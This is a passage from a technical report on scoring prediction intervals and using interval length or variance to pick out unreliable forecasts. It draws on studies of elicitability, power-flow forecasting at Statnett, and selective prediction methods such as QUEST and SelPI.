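The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ, so a miss of 3 adds 3 at every level. In the example with outcome 23, the 90% interval contributes 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 to the sum, with 0.5 from the length and 3 from the miss. Bracher and colleagues use this split to separate sharpness from the penalties for predicting too high or too low. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses eleven levels, from 10% to 98%.

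Using several levels makes the weighted score less dependent on the choice of any one level. With many levels, it approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predictive distribution with the outcome y. That score equals E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution.

### Which summaries a score can reward

A summary of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring function gives the best expected score only for reporting the summary's true value. Quantiles are elicitable through the pinball loss, and so is the equal-tailed interval, because its endpoints are two quantiles.

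The variance is not elicitable on its own. Suppose some score did reward honest reports of the variance, and consider two possible distributions for an outcome, N(0, 1) and N(10, 1).

1. Both have variance 1, so under either distribution a report of 1 has a lower expected score than any other report.
2. Now let a coin toss decide which distribution produces the outcome. The expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under the two distributions.
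3. A report of 1 must therefore still be best.
4. But the variance of the outcome is now 26, because the distance between the two means adds 25. The score rewards the wrong answer.

The same argument rules out scoring interval length on its own, so the advantage of intervals is not decisive. The 90% interval has length 3.29 under each distribution, but 12.6 when a coin toss chooses between them. A score can reward a forecaster for reporting the length honestly only if the forecaster also reports where the interval lies.

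Likewise, a score can reward an honest variance if the forecaster also reports the mean. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) explains that the averages of Y and Y² are jointly elicitable, and the variance is the average of Y² minus the square of the mean. One suitable score for a reported mean m and variance v is

(y − m)²/v + ln v.

For a forecast with mean m and variance v, the expected Dawid–Sebastiani score is [σ² + (μ − m)²]/v + ln v, where μ and σ² are the true mean and variance. It is lowest when m = μ and v = σ². Pourkamali-Anaraki's normal networks in effect minimised half of this quantity during training. Forecasters almost always publish a central forecast with their standard error, so elicitability is a weak reason to prefer intervals over standard errors.

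The choice between types of interval matters more. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the shortest interval is not elicitable for broad classes of distributions. Their argument also uses mixtures. At the 90% level, one of their examples compares two distributions:

| Distribution | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 5 | Shortest 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0 to 1 |
| B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 to 2 |

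The probability is spread evenly within each range. If some score rewards honest reports of the shortest interval, "0 to 1" must have a better expected score than "0 to 2" under A and a worse one under B. As the weight on B in a mixture of the two distributions increases from 0 to 1, the difference between the two expected scores changes steadily from one sign to the other, so the two reports tie at some weight.

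But the two intervals should never tie in a mixture. Once B has any weight, the range from 0 to 1 holds less than 90% of the probability, and 0 to 2 is the only shortest interval that holds at least 90%. That interval should then score strictly better, so no such score can exist.

Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about shortest intervals in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2020). Both proofs require the class of distributions to include suitable mixtures. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a score could work for mixtures of normal distributions, which forecasters often use.

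A forecaster who reports the shortest interval will therefore do badly on a score meant for equal-tailed intervals. In the earlier example of an exponential wait with a mean of 1 hour, the equal-tailed 90% interval has an expected interval score of 3.97. The shortest interval is 22% shorter but has a worse expected score of 4.30, because 10% of outcomes exceed its upper limit of 2.30 hours, compared with 5% for the equal-tailed interval. A competition that uses the interval score should tell entrants to report equal-tailed intervals.

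The modal interval, which has a fixed length, is elicitable. Brehmer and Gneiting show that it has essentially only one suitable score, which is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. A delivery company could therefore compare forecasters who give two-hour windows by counting how many deliveries arrive within each forecaster's windows.

### The best possible score

Even a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets a positive interval score on average. Let l and u be the true α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles of a continuous distribution. The expected penalty for outcomes above u is 2/α, times the probability α/2 of such an outcome, times the average distance beyond u. The first two factors cancel, which leaves

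E[Y | Y > u] − u.

The penalty below the interval is l − E[Y | Y < l] by the same reasoning. Adding both to the length u − l gives the best possible expected score:

E[Y | Y > u] − E[Y | Y < l].

This score is the average outcome above the interval minus the average outcome below it. The interval's endpoints cancel, so they affect the score only by determining which outcomes fall outside the interval. Each average is the expected shortfall of one tail. *Isotonic regression for functionals of elicitation complexity greater than one* (2021) notes that expected shortfall is the lowest achievable expected loss for a quantile, as the variance is the lowest achievable expected squared error for the mean.

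The table gives the length and best expected score of the 90% interval for four shapes with variance 1.

| Shape | Length | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.12 | 3.29 |
| Normal | 3.29 | 4.13 |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 2.72 | 4.47 |
| Laplace | 3.26 | 4.67 |

The t interval is 17% shorter than the normal interval, but its expected score is 8% worse because its misses are so much larger. Length and score agree at the 50% level, where the t interval is shorter and scores better (2.13 against 2.54), and at the 99% level, where it is longer and scores worse (10.29 against 5.78).

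A short interval can have a high expected penalty even when the forecaster is honest. A forecaster could publish the distance between the two tail averages in advance as a measure of reliability, since it reflects risks beyond the interval that the length does not. In the earlier example of a $100,000 loan, raising the chance of a total loss from 4% to 6% increases the length of the 90% interval from zero to $100,000, but the best expected score rises only from $80,000 to $100,000.

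The score also works better than length for counts. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example with outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3, in which the four valid equal-tailed intervals range in length from 1 to 3. They calculate that all four have an expected score of 3, because any extra length reduces the expected penalty by exactly the same amount.

Because the interval score is sensitive to the tails, its expected value is finite only if the outcome's mean is finite. For a Cauchy outcome, the 90% interval has a finite length, but the average score does not converge as forecasts accumulate. The interval score still applies to more distributions than the score for a mean and variance, which requires a finite variance.

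Brehmer and Gneiting's general formula applies an increasing function to the interval's endpoints and the outcome before calculating the penalties. If the function is bounded, the expected score is finite for every distribution, and the true quantiles are still the best endpoints to report. But very large misses then count for little more than moderate ones.

The interval score is not robust to recording errors either. In Nau's data, 80% of the observations fell between 61 and 126. For an 80% interval, the score multiplies the distance by which an outcome misses the interval by 10, so an outcome of 163 adds a penalty of 370, but mistyping it as 1,630 raises the penalty to 15,040. Using quantiles can protect the interval from a bad record, but that record still makes the comparison between forecasters unreliable.

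Genuine large misses can also decide which method scores better. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, forecast changes in US inflation as they would stand after later data revisions. One version of the method used all past revisions, and another used only those with a matching forecast on record. For the price index of personal consumption, using all revisions lowered the average score of 90% intervals from 4.05 to 3.01 over 21 months. Most of the gain came from avoiding a few large misses, but the version with less data did better in more of the individual months.

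Differences in scale can dominate an average in the same way. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions whose answers ranged from fractions to numbers above 100,000. They scored the intervals on a log scale, so an interval from 100 to 200 counts the same as one from 1 million to 2 million. The score remains proper because taking logarithms doesn't change the probabilities of equal-tailed intervals. All 11 models were overconfident, with coverage of at most 79%. GPT-5.4 had slightly better coverage than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%) but a clearly worse score.

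Scores are also comparable only when the forecasts cover the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a forecaster in a place with predictable weather can have a better average score than a more skilful forecaster elsewhere.

### A comparison on power cables

Statnett, Norway's grid operator, published a comparison of ten methods in 2026. It needs to predict the flow that a balancing market will produce through the cables between Norway and Denmark before the market clears. The errors are larger when more capacity is available, and they are often lopsided because the flow cannot exceed the capacity. The test spanned 58 days, with a target coverage of 80%. The table shows six of the methods, with lengths and scores in megawatts.

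| Method | Average length | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from the training data | 146 | 74% | 307 |
| Errors from the last 20 time steps | 148 | 56% | 413 |
| Quantile regression with decision trees | 151 | 80% | 218 |
| Conformal, scaled errors | 155 | 78% | 269 |
| Conformal, plain absolute errors | 175 | 80% | 300 |
| Bayesian neural network, normal errors | 220 | 80% | 318 |

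The first method would rank best on length alone, with the second close behind even though it misses 44% of outcomes. Comparing coverage alone would not separate quantile regression from the plain conformal method or the neural network. The interval score gives quantile regression a much better score than the others.

Subtracting the length from the score gives the average penalty, which is 67 for quantile regression and 125 for the plain conformal method. Both miss about 20% of outcomes, so the average miss is about 34 megawatts for quantile regression and 62 for the conformal method. Less than a third of the difference in their scores comes from length. The rest comes from the size of the misses, which neither length nor coverage measures.

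Statnett also scored the cables' capacity limits as if they were a prediction interval. The limits contain every outcome and are 304 megawatts apart on average, so their score is 304, better than four of the ten methods. Truncating the quantile regression intervals at those limits shortened them from 151 to 147 megawatts without reducing coverage, and improved their score from 218 to 214.

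## Does interval length identify the unreliable forecasts?

Scores compare forecasters over many cases, but someone who already has a forecaster needs to decide which of its forecasts to act on. For example, a lender might accept the house valuations that look most reliable and send an appraiser to the other houses. Researchers call this selective prediction.

For this question, only the order in which a reliability measure ranks the cases matters. To test that order, one answers only the cases rated most reliable, varies the share answered, and plots the average loss on the answered cases against that share. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) describes this curve for squared errors. The paper calls the share answered "coverage", but in this report "coverage" always means the share of outcomes inside their intervals.

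The valuations of the nine houses used earlier to illustrate conformal prediction were off by $22,000 on average. If a lender ranked the houses by σ̂ and accepted only the six ordinary ones, the average error would be $10,000.

An uncertainty measure unrelated to the errors gives a flat curve on average. An oracle that sorts cases by their actual losses gives the lowest possible curve. Forecasters generally can't match it, because part of every error is due to chance.

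### The case for variance

Suppose that errors cost their square. For any forecast f at input x,

E[(Y − f)² | x] = σ²(x) + (f − μ(x))².

Forecasting the conditional mean removes the last term and leaves σ²(x), so the expected loss on any group of answered cases is the average of their variances. For any given share of cases answered, that average is lowest when the forecaster answers the cases with the smallest variances.

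When declining a case carries a fixed penalty λ, the corresponding rule in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (Noskov, Fishkov and Panov, 2023) is to forecast the conditional mean if the conditional variance σ²(x) is below λ and to decline otherwise. If the lender considers an appraisal as bad as a squared error of ($20,000)², it should accept valuations with a standard error below $20,000.

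This argument assumes nothing about the distribution's shape except that its variance is finite. Under squared loss, interval length can therefore identify unreliable forecasts at best as well as the true variance does. In the earlier comparison, the t forecast had a shorter 90% interval than the normal forecast but a 21% higher expected squared error, so choosing it for its shorter interval would be a mistake.

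In practice, forecasters have to estimate the variance. If the distribution has the same shape at every x, true interval length and true variance rank cases in the same order. With heavy tails, the length is often easier to estimate precisely. Estimated length could then rank cases better than estimated variance, even under squared loss.

The best ranking on average can also be bad for some people. Shah and colleagues construct an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The noise variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂ for 90% of people and 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂) for the other 10%. A forecaster who doesn't know which group a person belongs to gets a variance that mostly reflects the majority, and so treats a low x₂ as a sign of low noise, even though it means higher noise for the minority.

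| Share answered | Mean squared error, majority | Mean squared error, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.052 | 0.144 |

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in data on annual medical expenses. As the model predicted fewer cases, its error fell for women, who were the majority, and rose for men. Ranking by interval length would not fix this, because intervals based on the same inputs would also mostly describe the majority.

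### Other losses need other rankings

The same reasoning works for any loss. The forecaster chooses the report with the lowest expected loss and ranks cases by that expected loss.

| Loss | Best report | Best figure for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | Variance |
| Absolute error | Median | Average distance from the median |
| 1 if the error exceeds a tolerance τ, otherwise 0 | Middle of the modal interval of length 2τ | Probability outside that interval |
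| Interval score | Equal-tailed interval | Gap between the average outcomes beyond its two ends |
| Minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome | Whole distribution | Entropy |

These figures can disagree even for symmetric distributions with similar standard deviations. The next table compares three forecasts, each centred on zero.

| | Uniform, σ = 0.95 | Normal, σ = 1 | Student t, ν = 3, σ = 1.1 |
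|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Expected absolute error | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chance of an error above 0.5 | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| Chance of an error above 1.5 | 8.8% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Chance of an error above 3 | 0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Length of 90% interval | 2.96 | 3.29 | 2.99 |

Ranking the forecasts by absolute error reverses the order that squared error gives. If the error only has to stay within a fixed tolerance, the t forecast is the best of the three at a tolerance of 0.5 and the worst at 3. No measure of reliability can therefore be best for users who judge errors in all these different ways.

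Ranking the forecasts by the length of their 90% intervals gives the same order as a tolerance of 1.5, which is close to half the length of these intervals. Interval length also has its own optimality result. Suppose an error above τ incurs a loss of 1, a smaller error incurs no loss, and declining to forecast incurs a loss of λ. The forecaster should answer if some range of length 2τ contains the outcome with probability at least 1−λ. Such a range exists whenever the shortest interval of level 1−λ is no longer than 2τ.

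For example, suppose a lender can tolerate valuation errors of up to $30,000, and an appraisal costs a tenth as much as a larger error. If the valuation is in the middle of its shortest 90% interval, the lender should accept it when that interval is no longer than $60,000. The ratio of the two costs determines the 90% level. If appraisals became cheaper, the lender would need a higher level, and interval lengths at that level could rank the houses differently.

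### Deriving measures from scoring rules

Several papers from 2025 generalize this reasoning by choosing a proper score and using the best expected score as the measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to forecasts of numbers. Squared error gives the variance, and the logarithmic score gives the entropy. For a normal forecast, the continuous ranked probability score gives σ/√π.

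All of these measures increase with σ, so they rank normal forecasts identically. Their rankings can differ for an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose forecasts are averaged, because a mixture of normal distributions can have many shapes. Fishkov and colleagues compared four uncertainty scores on ensembles of normal forecasts, using a summary of the selective-prediction curve on which lower values are better. The measures of total uncertainty had values between 0.318 and 0.323, with standard deviations of 0.007, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

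The measure's components mattered more. The average noise variance scored 0.357, and adding the disagreement between the models' means improved the score to 0.320. But each model assumed normal noise, so the experiment provides little evidence about noise that is skewed or has several peaks.

The differences are easier to see in classification, where the outcome is a category. Suppose a valuer assigns houses to price bands. One house has a 50% chance of being in each of two bands. Another has a 60% chance of being in one band and a 10% chance of being in each of four others.

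| Score | Measure | First house | Second house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Entropy | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Brier (squared error of the probabilities) | 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Zero-one | Chance that the likeliest band is wrong | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A lender who only wants the right band should accept the forecast for the second house first, even though its entropy is much higher. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, conclude that no single measure is best and that, for selective prediction, the measure should be based on a score that matches the loss the user cares about. In an earlier version of the argument, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), they also say that selective prediction should use total uncertainty. Measures of disagreement between models did better on other tasks.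 Mutual information, which measures disagreement about the whole set of probabilities, was best at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) also treats uncertainty measures as consequences of a chosen loss, so variance and entropy can give different results without contradiction. The claim that interval length is more robust therefore cannot mean that it ranks forecasts better for everyone.

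### Ranking by the size of the highest-density region

Goring and colleagues object to starting from a loss. Their method, QUEST, measures uncertainty by the total size of the highest-density region, either at one level or averaged over all levels. They defend it with a set of axioms, adapted from earlier work:

- No measure of uncertainty is negative.
- Uncertainty about a model's parameters is zero if the forecaster is certain of them.
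- Flattening a distribution, by moving probability from where the density is high to where it is low, never reduces uncertainty. This applies both to outcomes and to beliefs about parameters.
- Flattening beliefs about the parameters without changing their mean increases both parameter uncertainty and total uncertainty. A weaker version only forbids a decrease.
- Shifting those beliefs without changing their spread leaves parameter uncertainty unchanged.

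Goring and colleagues prove that QUEST's measures of noise and parameter uncertainty satisfy these axioms, although the fixed-level version satisfies only the weaker form of the fourth. QUEST's measure of total uncertainty violates even the weaker form. They defend this exception by arguing that an overconfident forecaster who spreads out their beliefs may move closer to the truth.

Entropy violates the first axiom, since a uniform distribution of length 0.5 has an entropy of −0.69. Variance violates the third, because it fell in the earlier example when probability moved from the two peaks into the middle. But that change reduces the expected squared error from 9.06 to 7.51, so someone with squared-error loss has good reason to reject that axiom. The axioms describe one idea of uncertainty, but they are not evidence that it suits every decision.

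Goring and colleagues also tested QUEST on three kinds of simulated data, with x spread evenly between −2 and 2:

| Setting | Distribution of the outcome at x | Standard deviation, from x = 0 to x = ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Normal | 0.54 to 2.51 |
| Skewed | One peak, with skewness that grows with the distance of x from 0 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Two-peaked | Two equal normal peaks, each with standard deviation 0.2, which move apart as x moves away from 0 | 0.54 to 2.51 |

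They trained ensembles of ten networks on 1,000 cases and tested them on 500, repeating each experiment 20 times. The forecast was the mode of the ensemble's distribution. The loss was the log of the true density at its mode minus the log of that density at the forecast. It is zero when the forecast is the most likely value, however far the outcome falls from it.

The version of QUEST averaged over all levels ranked the cases better than variance and entropy did in all three settings. The fixed-level version did no worse than either, and beat variance only in the two-peaked setting.

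Both the loss and the rankings used the true density, which forecasters never have. QUEST measures total uncertainty by dividing the size of the true distribution's region by 1 − d. The term d measures how much the true and forecast distributions differ within their own regions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The rival measures also used the true distribution. For instance, the variance measure included the squared gap between the true and forecast means.

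Any difference in performance probably comes mainly from how each measure penalised the gap between forecast and truth. In the two-peaked setting, the true 90% region has a total length of about 1.3 at every x, because the peaks move apart without widening, so its size barely distinguishes one case from another. In the other two settings, the region's size and the variance both grow as x moves away from 0, so ranking the true distributions by either one gives the same order.

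Goring and colleagues then replaced the true density with the density of the ensemble member that best fitted the data, and the advantage largely disappeared. The fixed-level version did about as well as the rivals. The version averaged over all levels did worse than the rivals in both one-peaked settings and only slightly better with two peaks.

Another experiment used active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses the cases it is most uncertain about and learns their outcomes. QUEST did about as well as variance and entropy, although only variance and entropy were calculated from the true density in this test. These experiments are therefore weak evidence for using the region's size in practice, and they did not test the length of a single interval.

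### Long intervals and missed outcomes

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, tested interval length on 18 tabular datasets with 308 to about 582,000 cases each. Their neural networks gave a 95% interval and a point forecast inside it. They asked whether length could identify two kinds of failure: misses, which are outcomes outside their intervals, and large point errors, which are errors above the median among outcomes inside their intervals.

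They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a longer interval than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means length separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, failures tend to have shorter intervals.

Interval length had a median AUROC of 0.72 for identifying large point errors but only 0.38 for identifying misses, where the outcome fell outside the interval. The first result follows partly from arithmetic, because the error cannot exceed the interval's length when the forecast and the outcome are both inside it. An AUROC of 0.38 means that the forecast that missed had the shorter interval in about 62% of comparisons with forecasts that did not miss.

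With perfect intervals, interval length would have an AUROC of 0.5 for identifying misses, not 1. If every 95% interval has conditional coverage of 95%, long and short intervals both miss 5% of the time, so length is unrelated to whether an interval misses. An AUROC of 0.5 does not prove that intervals are well calibrated, however, because constant-length intervals also score 0.5, since every comparison is a tie.

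An AUROC of 0.38 therefore indicates a calibration fault, but the fault may be small. If half of the intervals are short and miss 7.5% of outcomes, and the rest are long and miss 2.5%, the AUROC is 0.37 while average coverage is 95%. Errors in the estimated lengths can produce this pattern. Among cases with the same true spread, intervals that are too short miss more often, as they did for the forecaster who set lengths by tossing a coin.

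Estimation error is a more likely explanation, given the training objective. The networks were trained to minimise the length of intervals that contained their outcomes while keeping average coverage at 95%. With normal noise, the ideal solution gives lower coverage to the more volatile cases, as in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, so longer intervals would usually miss more often. Rubi and Katz found that longer intervals missed less often.

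Declining to forecast cases with long intervals can reduce coverage among the rest. When Rubi and Katz kept the roughly 70% of cases with the shortest intervals, median coverage was only 89%. Conformal calibration on all cases would not guarantee coverage for the selected cases, because they are no longer exchangeable with the full calibration set.

### Unfamiliar cases

The fitted interval length mainly describes the scatter of outcomes in the training data. If few training cases are near x, the model extrapolates the length from elsewhere, and ordinary training doesn't force it to lengthen the interval. For example, a model trained on suburban houses could give a short interval for a lighthouse.

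Estimated variance has the same weakness. Noskov and colleagues address it by requiring stronger evidence where data are scarce. Instead of answering whenever the estimated variance σ̂²(x) is below the cost λ, their method answers only if

σ̂²(x) ≤ λ(1 − z√(2/m)),

where m is the effective number of past cases near x. Setting z to 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a case whose true variance is λ or more to about 5% in large samples. With 50 nearby cases, the estimated variance must be below 0.67λ, and with 10 it must be below 0.26λ. With five or fewer, the method always declines. The 2 in the formula assumes normal noise, and heavier tails would require a larger margin.

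Another approach uses the disagreement between models in an ensemble, which should be larger where data are scarce. Rubi and Katz trained ensembles of five networks and ranked cases by the variance of the networks' point forecasts. This variance predicted misses with an AUROC of 0.58, better than interval length did, but selecting cases by it usually gave larger point errors than selecting them by the ensemble's own interval length. Disagreement between the means did much better in Fishkov and colleagues' experiments, where it scored 0.325 by itself. The two studies used different kinds of network and different summaries, so they do not show when disagreement is enough.

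### A selector trained to predict failures

Rubi and Katz's method, SelPI, learns which cases to decline. It adds two outputs to the network, one trained to detect likely misses and the other to detect large point errors. The network gives a forecast only if both outputs accept the case. The first output had an AUROC of 0.79 for misses. The second had an AUROC of only 0.65 for large point errors, which was worse than interval length.

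The table compares selection by SelPI and by length for the same networks, with about 70% of cases answered. The figures are medians over the 18 data sets.

| Selection method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selector | 94.6% | 1.40 |
| Interval length | 88.7% | 2.25 |

The learned selector had a better interval score than selection by length on all 18 data sets. The intervals it accepted were typically 9% longer, but it reduced the penalties for outcomes outside the interval by 71%. A simpler version with one output was tested over a range of values for the share of forecasts it answered. It closed a median of 87% of the gap between selection by length and the oracle on the interval score, and 65% on point error.

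However, this comparison favours the learned selector. Rubi and Katz trained the selector and the intervals together, giving more weight to the cases that the selector accepted. Selecting by length therefore meant choosing some cases from which the network had learned less. A fairer comparison is with a separate interval network, trained on all cases and ranked by its own interval lengths. With 70% of cases answered, the learned selector had a lower point error than this network on 14 of the 18 data sets, and the median reduction across all 18 was about 4%. On data about the condition of naval engines, the learned selector's error was more than twice that of the separate network.

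The selector's success at predicting misses is also evidence that the intervals were poorly calibrated. Braun and colleagues use the same reasoning when they train a classifier to check conditional coverage. A forecaster who can predict misses could therefore correct the intervals instead of declining those cases. The correction would also make interval length more informative.

Rubi and Katz also examined the 20% of cases with the highest values of whichever input best tracked the errors. The selector declined these cases more often than usual, by a median of 19 percentage points, compared with 5 points for selection by length. Because they chose the input after seeing the errors, the test is better evidence that the selector responds to difficult cases than that it responds to unfamiliar ones.

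The selector's advantage over length nearly disappeared where the noise was almost constant. The selector closed only 16% of the gap to the oracle in point error for power-plant output and 15% for air pollution. For estimating people's ages from photographs, it closed less than 1%. The interval score for that task improved only from 52.99 to 51.95, while the oracle's was 38.20.
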